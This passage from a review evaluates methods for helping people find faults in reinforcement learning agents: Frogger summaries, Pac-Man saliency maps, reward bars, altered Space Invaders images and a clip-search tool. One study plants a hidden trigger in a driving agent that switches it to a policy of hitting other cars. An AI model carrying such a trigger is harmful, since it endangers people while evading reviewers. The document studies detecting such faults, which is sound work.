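|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxima | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Certain | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Frequent | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
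| Maxima and minima | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One clip of each kind | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Single sequence | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Summaries that showed only good moments misled people about the high-vision agent. Its maxima, like the optimised agent's, are mostly moments when the frog sits on a log facing the lilypads. The clips therefore showed it doing well on the river, but in the full games it spent most of its time on the road. Participants who saw only maxima, or only actions the agent was certain about, were badly wrong about where it spent its time, with a divergence of 0.70.

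Summaries of only bad moments had the opposite effect. Participants who saw only minima or uncertain actions underrated the optimised agent, many of whose minima occur when a new frog starts at the bottom of the screen. Summaries of minima also made the three agents look about equally weak, although the optimised one reached much higher levels.

Mixing opposites helped on average. The mean divergence over both region questions and all three agents was 0.28 for the mixed pairs and 0.36 for the single criteria. Most of the improvement came from the pair of frequent and infrequent states, the only summary that stayed below 0.1 in all four columns of the table that don't concern the fear-water agent's practice. Mixing maxima and minima gave the worst result of all 11 types on where the optimised agent needed practice. Balancing good and bad moments therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate impression,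 even of the agent that plays best.

People who saw a summary with one clip of every kind misjudged how the agents compared. Sequeira and Gervasio think the variety confused them. Half of the clips also showed rare or uncertain situations, which could have made the agents look worse than they were. But on the region questions, this summary did as well as the single sequence, with a mean divergence of 0.27 for both, so the paper's conclusion that it performed poorly overall is too strong.

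People who saw one clip of every kind were the least confident, and those who saw the sequence were the most confident. This was the only clear difference in confidence, and the overall effect of summary type did not reach the study's 1% threshold (p = 0.047). The sequence did fairly well for a single clip, especially at showing how much help each agent needed relative to the others. But people who saw it were no better than most at saying where the fear-water agent needed practice.

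### The agent that feared water

No summary type led viewers to identify the fear-water agent's weakness, and the divergence on where it needed practice ranged from 0.44 to 0.80. According to Sequeira and Gervasio, the summaries gave the impression that the agent needed practice about equally in every region, when it actually had difficulty jumping onto logs.

The divergence scores are weak evidence for this because the answer key contained no deaths on the river. Correctly ticking "river" would have raised the score, so a high score could have come from participants who found the fault. This probably didn't happen, since the type of summary had no significant effect on how often people ticked "river" for this agent. No selection of clips made the fault stand out.

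Many participants noticed that the agent needed help. When they saw the sequence, or clips of maxima, certain actions or infrequent states, their ratings of how much help the three agents needed closely matched the relative number of lives lost. Someone choosing among the agents would have good reason to avoid this one, but wouldn't know to check the penalty for drowning.

The paper also compares participants' ratings of each agent with its actual results, using the Hellinger distance, another score from 0 to 1. Here the fear-water agent scored 0.98 or 0.99 with every summary. This looks like a spectacular failure, but it may be largely a product of the formula. For two bell curves with the same average and spreads σ₁ and σ₂, the distance is

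H = √(1 − √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)))

If one spread is close to zero, H is close to 1 even when the averages match. The fear-water agent always finished on level 1 and lost three lives, so its results had no spread. Participants would have had to agree almost unanimously to get a low score.

### Was its behaviour too uniform?

Sequeira and Gervasio blame the agent's limited behaviour, arguing that different criteria select similar clips when an agent does much the same thing in every game. Some evidence supports this. The agent met only 194 distinct states, against 348 for the optimised agent and 390 for the high-vision one. The choice of summary also affected people's ratings of this agent's ability far less than their ratings of the other two agents. To keep clips varied, the program gave priority to moments with different game scores, which probably doesn't work well for an agent that never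 reaches a lilypad.

But the summaries of this agent differed. The divergence for where it spent its time ranged from 0.03 with minima to 0.60 with maxima, and the type of summary significantly affected how often people said the agent needed practice on the road. The study also had only one agent of this kind, so it can't separate the effect of uniform behaviour from the effect of this particular fault. A fairer test would add an equally monotonous agent with a different weakness.

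Uniform behaviour should also help, because viewers can recognise the short-sighted treasure hunter by its repetition. The fear-water agent's fault is harder to spot because it is something the agent doesn't do. If none of the four five-second clips shows the frog on a log, the viewer can't tell whether the frog never goes there or the program happened to select other moments.

A few words of explanation might have helped viewers find the flaw. The state this agent values most is on the grass at the left edge of the screen, with water ahead and a car behind. Viewers who know that the clip shows the state the agent values most can immediately see that something is wrong, because the goal is on the other side of the river. Without that information, they just see a frog standing on grass. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding short descriptions of what each clip is meant to convey, but they did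 not test the idea.

Their software also includes a check that could have caught the fault without a human viewer. The developer lists the states that count as goals, and the program reports any value maximum that isn't on the list. In Frogger, every maximum should have a lilypad directly ahead. The check flagged all three of the fear-water agent's maxima and none of the other agents'. Someone must write down the right goals in advance, which is easy in Frogger but could be much harder for a car.

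HIGHLIGHTS might also have done better here than it does with blind spots, because the fear-water agent rates jumping into the water far below its other options. State importance should therefore be very high at the river's edge, and a summary could have shown the frog repeatedly turning back. None of the 11 types used state importance, so this is a guess.

### Would performance figures have helped?

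Sequeira and Gervasio propose adding figures on the agent's overall performance to the clips. They did not test this either, but their data give an idea of what would happen.

The high-vision agent lost 3,027 of its 4,326 lives because it ran out of moves. Participants could hardly have seen this in the videos, since the researchers had removed the counter of remaining moves. A line of text listing how many lives the agent lost to each cause would have helped them a great deal.

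For the fear-water agent, the same line could make matters worse, because it would list 3,604 deaths by car and none by drowning, which suggests an agent that is excellent on the river and poor on the road. The average level of 1.0 would show that the agent fails, but not where. The most useful figure is the number of frogs that reached a lilypad (zero), ideally shown with the time spent on the river.

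A developer who already suspects a problem at the river would know to ask for those numbers, but a standard set of performance figures may well not include them. Averages can also hide rare failures, as they did with cars A and B.

### What viewers infer from a few clips

Participants were instructed to judge how each agent plays in general, not how it played in the clips, so they had to extrapolate. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that people did this using their own ideas of how a normal Frogger player behaves. Watching the three agents side by side may also have led participants to judge each one against the best and worst of the group.

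A later driving experiment isolated the effect of seeing a success or a failure. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, studied 231 people. Each watched a one-minute video of a simulated car on a motorway. Some saw the car reach a finish line, and others saw it crash at the end. Tambwekar and Gombolay note that the same policy produced both videos. Participants then received an explanation of the policy as a decision tree, one of two kinds of text, or a short program, and predicted what the car would do next.

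Seeing the crash significantly affected how participants responded to the explanations. Introducing a policy with one striking clip is therefore risky, even if the clip is genuine and a fuller explanation follows. The task was to predict the car's actions, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who saw the crash would be better at finding its cause. Ratings again differed from performance, as participants rated the text as more usable but predicted the car's behaviour better with the decision tree.

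*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) formally describes how people extrapolate from a language model's answers. Its human generalisation function gives a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly after the person sees how it answered another. In about 19,000 examples of such judgements collected for the study, people's beliefs changed in predictable ways.

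They also point out that a model can be better on every question and still do worse in use. Suppose model A answers 95% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones correctly. A user sees it fail a hard question, gives it only easy ones from then on, and gets 5% wrong answers. Model B answers 96% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly. The user happens to see it succeed on a hard question, gives it equal numbers of both kinds, and gets 27% wrong answers.

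The same thing can happen with clips of a policy. The maxima clips accurately showed that the high-vision agent could cross the river, but viewers wrongly assumed that it handled the road equally well. Making each clip more faithful would not fix this. The selection method has to account for what viewers will conclude about the situations they don't see.

### Later versions for deep reinforcement learning

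The Frogger agents store a separate Q-value for every state and action, which is possible because each met only a few hundred states. An agent that sees the game as an image rarely meets exactly the same state twice, so counting visits doesn't work. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022) adapted the approach to agents based on neural networks and tried it on a combat task in the strategy game StarCraft II. *IXDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) added the Atari game Breakout and a simulated one-legged robot.

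The newer version computes up to seven measures at every step. Confidence again depends on how evenly the policy spreads its choices, this time using the probabilities that the network gives each action. Another measure, incongruity, compares what happened with what the agent expected:

incongruity = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This is the error term from the Q-learning rule, with state values in place of Q-values. The closest replacement for visit counts is familiarity, measured by training several models to predict the next state and checking how much their predictions differ. Only the robot's training method supplied such models, so the criterion that worked best in Frogger was unavailable for the other two agents.

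The program can also group whole runs that have similar measurements, instead of choosing a few clips. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Sequeira and Gervasio divided 1,000 runs, each ending when the agent lost a life, into five groups. One group contained 63 runs, about 6% of the total, in which the agent lost the ball in exactly the same way, near the bottom right of the screen. A reviewer can see from the groups how common a failure is, which a single clip cannot show. The number of groups was partly a judgement, though. A standard measure of fit favoured 14, but the researchers chose five because the result was easier to present.

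In StarCraft II, the researchers looked for moments when a measure was far from its usual level. The agent was normally confident about how to use its aircraft, which can attack the enemy's main building without being shot down. In one run its confidence suddenly fell. The replay showed the aircraft turning back from the building while the agent's other units were fighting enemy soldiers. They suggest retraining the agent to keep its ground units out of such fights.

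In both cases, experts who had built the tool worked out what was wrong by watching the recordings it pointed them to. Neither paper includes a user study, and the 2023 version is meant for developers who know reinforcement learning well. Its results would need careful reading for an agent like the one that feared water, because the new value measure treats a high estimate as a sign that the agent is near its goal, and this agent's estimate was highest on the wrong side of the river.

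## Wrong goals and missing sight: adding reasons to the clips

Viewers of the Frogger clips could see a frog sitting on the grass but had to guess why it stayed there. Including the agent's reasons in the clips might have helped. Researchers have tried adding heat maps, breakdowns of the expected reward, videos of what would have happened after a different action, and altered screenshots. Most of these studies asked people to identify an agent's goal, but one asked them to find an agent that couldn't see part of the screen.

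### Heat maps over Pac-Man

A saliency map is a heat map laid over an image of the state that marks the pixels that most influenced the agent's decision. One way to make one is to cover a small patch of the screen and measure how much the Q-value of the chosen action changes. If covering a ghost changes the value from 50 to 20, and covering a distant pellet changes it from 50 to 49, the ghost appears much brighter than the pellet on the map. Saulières lists two other approaches, which use the network's gradients (how sensitive the decision is to each pixel) or an attention mechanism built into the network.

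Huber and colleagues used a method that works backwards. It starts with the Q-value of the chosen action and divides it among the neurons in the layer below, then divides each neuron's share again, until it reaches the pixels:

R_j = Σ_k R_k × z_jk / Σ_i z_ik

Here R_k is the share already given to neuron k, and z_jk is the positive contribution of neuron j to neuron k. If a neuron has a share of 12 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs receive 9 and 3. In most of the layers that process the image, Huber and colleagues gave the whole share to the largest contributor, so the split would be 12 and 0. In the game Pac-Man, the standard version highlighted nearly every object, while their version concentrated on the area around Pac-Man.

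They also replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, to check whether the maps depended on what the agent had learned. The maps did change, but they were poor at distinguishing one action from another, a serious weakness in maps meant to explain why the agent chose a particular action.

The study used three agents: one trained on the ordinary game score, one rewarded only for eating power pellets, and one that lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. The 133 participants saw either random clips or clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the variant that avoids near-duplicates, and either kind came with or without saliency maps. This design separates the effect of choosing better clips from the effect of adding maps. Every summary had five clips of 21 states each.

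For each agent, participants picked up to three objects from a list of six that they thought mattered most to its strategy. They gained points for objects tied to the agent's goal and for Pac-Man, whose position was the main source of information for all three agents. They lost points for most wrong choices. In a separate task, they judged which agent in each pair was the better player.

| Clips | Saliency maps | Average object score, three agents together | Correct choices of the better player |
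|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important and varied | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important and varied | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Choosing important states raised the object score significantly, with or without maps. It also helped people choose the better player, though the difference was significant only without maps. Adding maps made no significant difference to either task. The closest result to significance was a rise from 54% to 65% with random clips (p = 0.06).

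Participants also described each agent's strategy in their own words. Among those who saw important clips, the average score was 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without, but the difference was again not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Most of this gain came from people writing that the agent attended mainly to the area around Pac-Man. Viewers could earn the point for that answer just by describing where the green highlighting was.

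Naming the agent's goal is closer to finding a wrong reward, and on that task the choice of clips helped but the maps did not. Huber and colleagues suspect that the agents weren't attending directly to the objects they were pursuing. If so, even an accurate map of the power-pellet agent would not highlight the power pellets. Many viewers may also have ignored the maps, since fewer than a third of the explanations they gave for their answers mentioned the maps. Some found the highlighting hard to follow in a video.

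### Splitting up the expected reward

Reward decomposition shows what kind of reward the agent expects. The developers first split the reward function into parts, such as one for speed and one for keeping to the right-hand lane. During training, the agent learns a separate Q-value for each part c, and it chooses the action with the highest total:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Suppose a car comes up behind a slow lorry and has these estimates:

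| Action | Speed | Right-hand lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| Stay behind | 6 | 9 | 15 |

A clip would show the car overtaking, which looks sensible. The reward totals show only that the car slightly prefers to overtake. The separate parts of those totals show that it gives up 7 points of lane reward to gain 8 points for speed. If the developers wanted a car that nearly always keeps right, they now have a reason to check how they weighted the two rewards.

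Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In their study, 127 people judged four highway-driving agents and 159 judged three Pac-Man agents. The driving agents differed in how much reward they had received for speeding up, changing lanes and being in the right-hand lane. For each pair of reward components, participants said which one the agent prioritised, or that it was indifferent between them.

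The design resembled the saliency study, with bar charts of the Q-values in place of heat maps. But because the bars change from state to state, people who got them saw still images instead of clips. The study therefore compares annotated stills with plain video, and doesn't measure what bars add to a video.

People who saw bars did significantly better in both environments. Showing important states helped only in Pac-Man, and only among people who didn't see bars. Overall, bars on important states were no better than bars on random ones.

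Combining bars with important states may have helped when an agent's preferences were close in strength. One driver, Fast and Furious, had earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People judged its preferences correctly 55% of the time with bars on important states, 44% with bars on random states, 26% with important clips and 18% with random clips. Some of these figures have overlapping uncertainty ranges. For a Pac-Man agent that narrowly preferred eating ghosts to eating ordinary pellets, the best group was correct only 31% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among three answers.

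Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well, since participants had to rank the reward parts and the bars displayed them. A further problem with Pac-Man is that the researchers worked out the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which are the numbers in the bars.

They had good reason to do so. One agent received the standard rewards, in which an ordinary pellet is worth 1 and a ghost at least 20. Ordinary pellets still influenced its choices most, because the maze contains so many of them. Someone reading only the reward function could easily get this wrong. Bars are useful when an agent pursues a different goal from the one its reward seems to describe.

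But they can't show a goal that the developers left out. The traffic-light controller from the first section would have a tall bar for cars passing and no bar for queue length. A reviewer who already knew that queues mattered might notice the missing bar.

### Showing the road not taken

Bars also don't show what the agent's choice leads to. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir showed this by adding a second, imaginary car to the video. At a chosen moment, their program makes the agent take its second-best action once and then follow its policy for another seven steps. The imaginary car appears as a red rectangle moving away from the real car along this alternative path.

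In their first study, 115 people judged the preferences of three highway drivers, with four scenes for each driver. In a second study, 49 people saw all three explanations so that they could compare them.

| What people saw | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 31% | (not tested) |
| Alternative outcomes | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Both together | 64% | 63% |

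This is a better test of adding bars to a video, and the gain of more than 20 percentage points appeared in both studies. One participant said the graphs showed how the agent was rewarded and the videos showed the results. But people given both explanations still got more than a third of the comparisons wrong.

The choice of scenes mattered here too. The researchers repeated the main study with scenes sampled by how often the agent met them. In the less informative scenes, people did worse than chance with either explanation alone and better than chance only with both.

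Participants did not prefer the explanation that worked best, so a developer choosing by popularity would have dropped it. In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked the alternative outcomes first, and 26 ranked the combination last, some because they found it confusing. In the first study, the people who saw only a summary gave the highest satisfaction ratings, although they were the least accurate. The differences in satisfaction were not significant.

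### The agent that couldn't see its ship

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) told people that an agent was faulty, which none of the studies described so far did. They planted the fault in an agent that played Space Invaders, a game in which the player moves a green ship along the bottom of the screen, shoots at descending aliens and shelters behind barriers. They trained one normal agent and one with its own ship masked out of its view.

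They chose this fault because people couldn't spot it by watching the agent play. Other faults they tried were easy to see. An agent that saw only half the screen stayed in that half, and one that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game hiding. The agent that couldn't see its ship took 160 million steps to train but eventually scored almost as well as the normal one.

To explain a decision, Olson and colleagues generated an altered screenshot, showing a small change to the scene that would make the agent act differently. If the agent is moving left and shooting, for instance, the altered image might have one alien missing, which means that without the alien it would move right. The program works on z, a compressed version of the network's internal representation of the scene. It looks for the nearest point z* at which the agent would take the other action, a′:

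minimise ‖z* − z‖² subject to the agent choosing a′ at z*

A second network, trained on recordings of the agent's play, turns the result into a picture. In a separate test, 30 people rated these pictures 4.0 out of 6 for realism, compared with 4.97 for real screenshots.

In the altered images for the faulty agent, the ship never moved, because moving it could not change the agent's decisions. One image isn't enough to reveal that the ship always stays in place. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) found the same pattern with another image generator. Both methods sometimes moved the ship for the normal agent, but neither moved it for the faulty agent, even when the researchers asked for the opposite action.

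The user study had 60 participants in two groups of 30. Everyone played the game for five minutes and then watched a full replay of one episode by each agent. The researchers told participants that one agent had a sensor malfunction. They had to say which agent it was, and whether it was blind to the aliens, bullets, ship or barriers.

Participants then looked at 20 screenshots, ten per agent, each next to a second image with the differences highlighted. For one group the second image was an altered version of the screenshot, and for the other it was the most similar real screenshot in which the agent acted differently, which the program found by searching 25 million frames. For each example, participants ticked the objects the agent seemed to pay attention to. They then saw a chart of their ticks and answered the original questions again.

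| Group | Picked the faulty agent: after replays | Picked the faulty agent: after images | Identified the fault: after replays | Identified the fault: after images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images | 57% | 90% | 0% | 60% |
| Similar real screenshots | 63% | 47% | 0% | 17% |

The rise from 57% to 90% is therefore among the same 30 people, before and after they saw the altered images. It measures only whether they could pick the faulty agent out of two. The rise from 0% to 60% is better evidence that people found the flaw. Someone guessing both the agent and the fault would be right 12.5% of the time.

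If all 60 participants had guessed after the replays, seven or eight would probably have been right, but none were. The recordings seem to have led them to other explanations, perhaps because an agent that plays well appears to know where its ship is. One participant noticed that the barriers had more damage on the ship's side and reasonably, but wrongly, inferred that the faulty agent couldn't see them.

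The improvement may not be due to people having a second try or to the chart organising their thoughts. The group with real screenshots had both, and its success at picking the faulty agent fell, though the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Many of its screenshots differed from the originals in too many ways. In one example for the faulty agent, the ship had moved, which hid the clue people needed.

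This is the strongest evidence so far that an explanation can help people locate a fault, but the task was much easier than a real review. Participants knew that exactly one agent was faulty, had a sound agent for comparison, and chose the fault from four options. The study didn't test for false alarms by showing people two sound agents. It also added 20 sets of images to two full replays, so it doesn't show that a short summary with altered images would be enough.

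### Plausible pictures and wrong causes

Saliency maps seem especially easy to misread. In pilot tests by Huber and colleagues, some people thought an agent was good because it spread its attention over many parts of the screen and so seemed to consider more information. In fact, it hadn't yet learned what was important. Pilot participants who knew about machine learning found the maps easier to interpret. In the main study, the 17 people with AI training also chose the better player more often with maps than without, but there were only four or five of them in each group.

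*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) tested such inferences by changing the scene. If a saliency map suggests that an agent is reacting to an object, a researcher can change the object and see whether the agent behaves differently. Olson and colleagues summarise the results as showing that saliency maps alone could lead people to wrong conclusions and should not serve as explanations of an agent's behaviour.

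The 2025 study by Towers and colleagues, in which people had to identify a Pac-Man agent's goal, shows how consistent these misreadings can be. People given saliency maps made with a method from *Explain Your Move* (2019) did no better than guessing. That paper had reported, based partly on a study of people looking at chess positions, that its maps were easier to interpret than earlier ones.

For each of the four goals, the most popular answer was a wrong one. This suggests that the maps misled people, since maps that were merely uninformative would probably have led to scattered wrong answers. People most often thought that the agent trying to lose a life was trying to eat dots (37 answers out of 100). Towers and colleagues explain that a map works only if the objects that matter for a goal are the same for people and for the network. A viewer who sees a glowing row of dots concludes that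 the agent is trying to eat them.

Confident answers were often wrong. When people saw a saliency map, their confident or very confident answers were right 24% of the time. When they saw a description of the agent's next action, their very confident answers were right 21% of the time. Accuracy clearly rose with confidence only when people saw the video of the agent acting from a similar situation, and very confident answers were then right 60% of the time.

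With the text and chart of expected rewards, people recognised the life-losing agent, which had the strangest goal, 50.5% of the time. That was slightly more often than with the video, but they did little better than guessing on the other three goals. The life-losing agent was the only one that expected negative rewards, so viewers just had to notice the minus sign. Like the bar charts, this explanation is useful for exposing a wrong goal if the goal clearly affects the numbers.

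Data on how an agent plays can also be a useful addition to the clips. In Pierson's *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, 232 people answered questions about Ms. Pac-Man agents using HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos, explanations built from data on the agents' play, or both. The questions covered the agents' next moves, the regions important to them, the risks they faced and their overall ability. The data-based explanations led to more correct answers than the videos. Participants' reported trust in their assessments was again a poor guide to whether those assessments were right.

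The evidence favours reward breakdowns for finding wrong goals and altered images for finding what an agent can't see. It is less clear how well each method would work on the other problem. Olson and colleagues didn't try reward bars or saliency maps on the agent that couldn't see its ship. *GANterfactual-RL* used altered images to show people which rewards Pac-Man agents valued most, but Towers and colleagues count it among the studies where participants did poorly but felt confident.

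Neither addition is likely to reveal the ambulance fault. Olson's participants could work out that the agent couldn't see the ship because the ship was in the game all along and they could see that its position never changed in the altered images. An image generator trained in a simulator without ambulances has no examples to draw one from, and the car's reward has no component for making way for one.

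## A hidden trigger and a strategy game: letting the reviewer search

In the studies described so far, researchers or an algorithm decided which moments people saw. A viewer who suspected that the Frogger agent avoided the river couldn't ask for more clips of it. Two groups of researchers have tried letting reviewers choose. One built a tool for searching recordings of a driving agent, and the other let experts search the predictions that a strategy-game agent makes before each move.

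### Clips on request

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2024) presents a tool that finds clips matching a reviewer's description. The main example is a simulated four-lane motorway, with lanes numbered from the top of the screen, where the agent drives a green car among blue ones.

Before anyone asks a question, the researchers run the agent many times and store the recordings. Someone who knows the task then defines a set of predicates, which are statements that are true or false in any state. "Lane 1" is true if the green car's vertical position falls within the top lane. "Behind" is true if a blue car is ahead of the green car in the same lane. Each predicate is a short piece of code, so a program can check it on every recorded state and nobody has to label states by hand. This produces a searchable list of facts alongside the video.

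The reviewer searches by using drop-down menus to specify how the clip starts, how it ends, and a constraint on what happens in between. The constraint can require that a predicate stays true, that it stops being true at some point, or that it gives way to another. A blank menu imposes no restriction. The motorway version offers 5 positions and 5 lanes for the start, 6 positions and 5 lanes for the end, and 40 constraints, which makes 30,000 possible queries.

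HIGHLIGHTS tends to leave out dangers that the agent hasn't learned about. The search doesn't use the agent's Q-values, so a query can find these dangers as easily as anything else, as long as they occur in the recordings and a predicate describes them.

### One query, from menu to clip

Suppose a reviewer wants to see the car cross from the top lane to the bottom one while following other traffic. She picks "lane 1" and "behind" for the start, "lane 4" for the end, and "behind stays constant" as the constraint. The program translates her choices into temporal logic, a notation for how facts change over time:

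lane 1 ∧ behind ∧ X(behind U lane 4)

The symbol ∧ means "and", X means "from the next state", and U means "until". The clip must start in lane 1 behind a car, and from the next state the agent must stay behind a car until it is in lane 4. Suppose one recording contains these seven states, which are invented:

| Step | Lane | Behind a car? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | No |
| 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | Yes |
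| 4 | 2 | Yes |
| 5 | 3 | Yes |
| 6 | 4 | Yes |
| 7 | 4 | No |

The program turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads one state at a time and tracks how much of the pattern has appeared. It reads forwards and stops at step 6, the earliest point at which a matching clip can end. It then reads backwards until it reaches a valid start at step 3. The reviewer sees steps 3 to 6, and the search resumes at step 7. The program reads each recording at most twice, and in a test of ten queries the search itself took about 0.2 seconds. The tool shows up to four matching clips at a time, picked at random, and the reviewer can ask for more.

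A query like this one returns only completed crossings, which is easy to miss. If the agent crashed in lane 3, the clip doesn't match because the agent never reached lane 4. One participant in the fault study, A3, added an end lane in the hope of seeing the agent fail, and the interviewer had to explain that failed attempts would not appear. A reviewer looking for failures should leave the end blank or search for the failure itself. The Frogger version of the tool lets reviewers choose drowning as the ending.

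An empty search result can also be informative. Nobody has tried this, but searching thousands of the fear-water frog's games with a predicate for standing on a log would have returned no matches, which would have revealed the fault.

### Thirteen people and a hidden trigger

A first study tested whether people without training in logic could use the menus. Forty people recruited online matched queries to videos and to written descriptions. On four of the six questions, about 90% of their answers were right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Nearly all the mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from misunderstanding the constraints.

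In the second study, Amitai and colleagues planted a fault by joining two policies, one that drove normally and one that tried to hit other cars. The normal policy was in control until the green car was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. This triggered the colliding policy, which was in control from then on.

The participants were 13 graduate students who had taken at least one course in AI or machine learning. Eight could search with queries. The other five had a list of 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, in order of importance, and could only step forwards and backwards through it.

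Everyone first practised on a different agent, picking its trigger from four options. They then watched the same two clips of the colliding agent, both of which included the trigger. The researchers told them that the agent was trying to hit other cars and asked what might trigger this. Finally, they used their tool to test their ideas and gave a single answer.

An exact answer scored 3 points, and an exact answer listed among several scored 2. A partly correct answer, such as one naming only one of the trigger's two conditions, scored 1. That example comes from an earlier version of the paper, which reported the same experiment (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023).

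| | Queries (8 people) | Ranked highlights (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score after the two clips | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| People who listed the exact trigger after the two clips | 2 | 4 |
| Average final score | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| People whose final answer was the exact trigger | 4 | 1 |
| Average number of clips watched while testing | 30 | 47 |

The group with highlights made better first guesses, but its average score then fell. Three of the four people who had listed the exact trigger replaced it with a vaguer answer. One of them had started with a perfect score. The query group improved while watching fewer clips.

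### Right answers that people couldn't test

Participant A3 used queries to choose between two possible triggers. After the two clips, A3 thought the trigger was being above another car, either in lane 2 only or in any lane. A search for "above" and lane 2 returned clips of the car starting to lose control. A3 then searched for "above" without specifying a lane, but most of the results were in lane 2, so A3 still couldn't tell which idea was right. A3 narrowed the search to other lanes, checked whether lane 2 alone was enough, and settled on the exact trigger after seven queries and 28 clips.

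Someone who believed "above" was the whole trigger could easily have stopped after the search without a lane, since most of the clips would have seemed to confirm it. Searching only for the suspected cause is a poor test, because a reviewer also needs clips in which part of the cause is missing. Such clips were awkward to find because the menus had no way to exclude a predicate, a feature participants later asked for.

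People with highlights could not run any such test. H2 said of the practice task that the "decision was based on what I saw most", but how often something appears in a list sorted by importance is weak evidence of what causes a fault. H5 said that even 100 videos would not help "because I need to refute". H5 then watched 108, which must have included many repeats, and finished with a lower score than before.

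The tools may also have affected what kinds of explanation people considered. The highlights group based its guesses on what had appeared in clips. Three of the eight people with queries proposed causes that nobody had shown them, such as speed, the act of changing lanes, or the agent regretting an action. Considering such causes probably lowered their first scores, but it didn't always lower their final ones. Participant A7, for example, first thought the fault occurred when the car fell behind faster traffic, but found the exact trigger after nine queries and 72 clips.

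Confidence was a somewhat better guide here than in the Pac-Man studies. Amitai and colleagues judged that six of the eight people with queries had good reason, given what they had seen, to change their confidence as they did. But at least one person became more confident in an answer that was only partly right.

### How much thirteen people can show

Four of eight people succeeded with queries and one of five with highlights. If the choice of tool had made no difference, dividing the same 13 people at random would still put at least four of the five successes in the query group about 32% of the time. Average scores rose 0.88 points with queries and fell 0.6 with highlights, but the highlights group started higher and had further to fall. The study therefore can't establish that querying works better on average. It does show that some people can find and confirm an exact trigger by querying,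 and it records in detail how people who couldn't query got stuck.

There are other reasons for caution. Amitai, who helped build the query tool, sat in on every session and answered questions. The paper argues that any influence he had was the same in both groups, but an interviewer may well give more useful hints about a tool he knows in detail. Also, the trigger consisted of two predicates that were in the menus, so every participant with queries could express the right answer.

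The main limitation is that participants knew there was a fault and what it looked like. Their task, finding what triggered it, is part of locating a fault, but a real reviewer would first have to notice that something was wrong. Nobody examined an agent without a fault, so there is no measure of how often reviewers raise false alarms.

The researchers knew the trigger, so they could at least score the answers. *DiLLS* (2026) studied an interactive tool for diagnosing failures in teams of language-model agents. It had no correct answers to compare with participants' diagnoses, so the researchers asked participants to point to evidence for each failure they reported.

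Amitai and colleagues suggest that a reviewer start with HIGHLIGHTS to get a general impression of the agent, then use queries to investigate anything odd. This is sensible because a fixed summary can give the reviewer a hypothesis they would never have thought to search for, which they can then test with queries. No group in the study had both tools, though. Six of the 13 people listed the exact trigger after just two clips, which is evidence that a summary can provide the hypothesis, but the researchers had chosen clips that showed the trigger, and HIGHLIGHTS might not have done so. People who used HIGHLIGHTS complained that its clips often showed the moments close to a crash without the events leading up to it.

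### A strategy agent's predictions

Some agents plan ahead, so a reviewer can search their plans as well as recordings. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied an agent that plays Tug of War, a game they built with the StarCraft II engine. Each player has one base in the top lane and one in the bottom lane. Every 30 seconds, the players buy buildings that produce three types of soldier (marines, immortals and banelings). The soldiers march along their lane and fight automatically. A player wins by destroying either of the opponent's bases. If no base is destroyed within 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

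Before each purchase, the agent builds a search tree of possible futures:

1. It picks 20 promising purchases for itself and 10 for its opponent.
2. For each of the 200 combinations, a neural network predicts the state of the game 30 seconds later.
3. From each predicted state, it considers 5 more purchases of its own and 3 of the opponent's, which gives up to 3,000 states one minute ahead.
4. Another network estimates the chance of winning from each of those states.
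5. The agent chooses the purchase that leaves it best off if the opponent replies as well as possible.

A viewer who sees the agent buy two marines may not know whether that was wise, especially if the agent is the better player. But a person can check each separate prediction in the tree against the rules of the game. Agents that react directly to the screen, like the Pac-Man agents, don't produce such a tree.

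### Five experts and thirteen lost games

The reviewers were three of the system's main software developers and two of the agent's main designers. They spent about four hours looking for flaws, using an interface that linked each point in a replay to its search tree. They chose 13 games that the agent had lost, reasoning that mistakes must have contributed to the losses.

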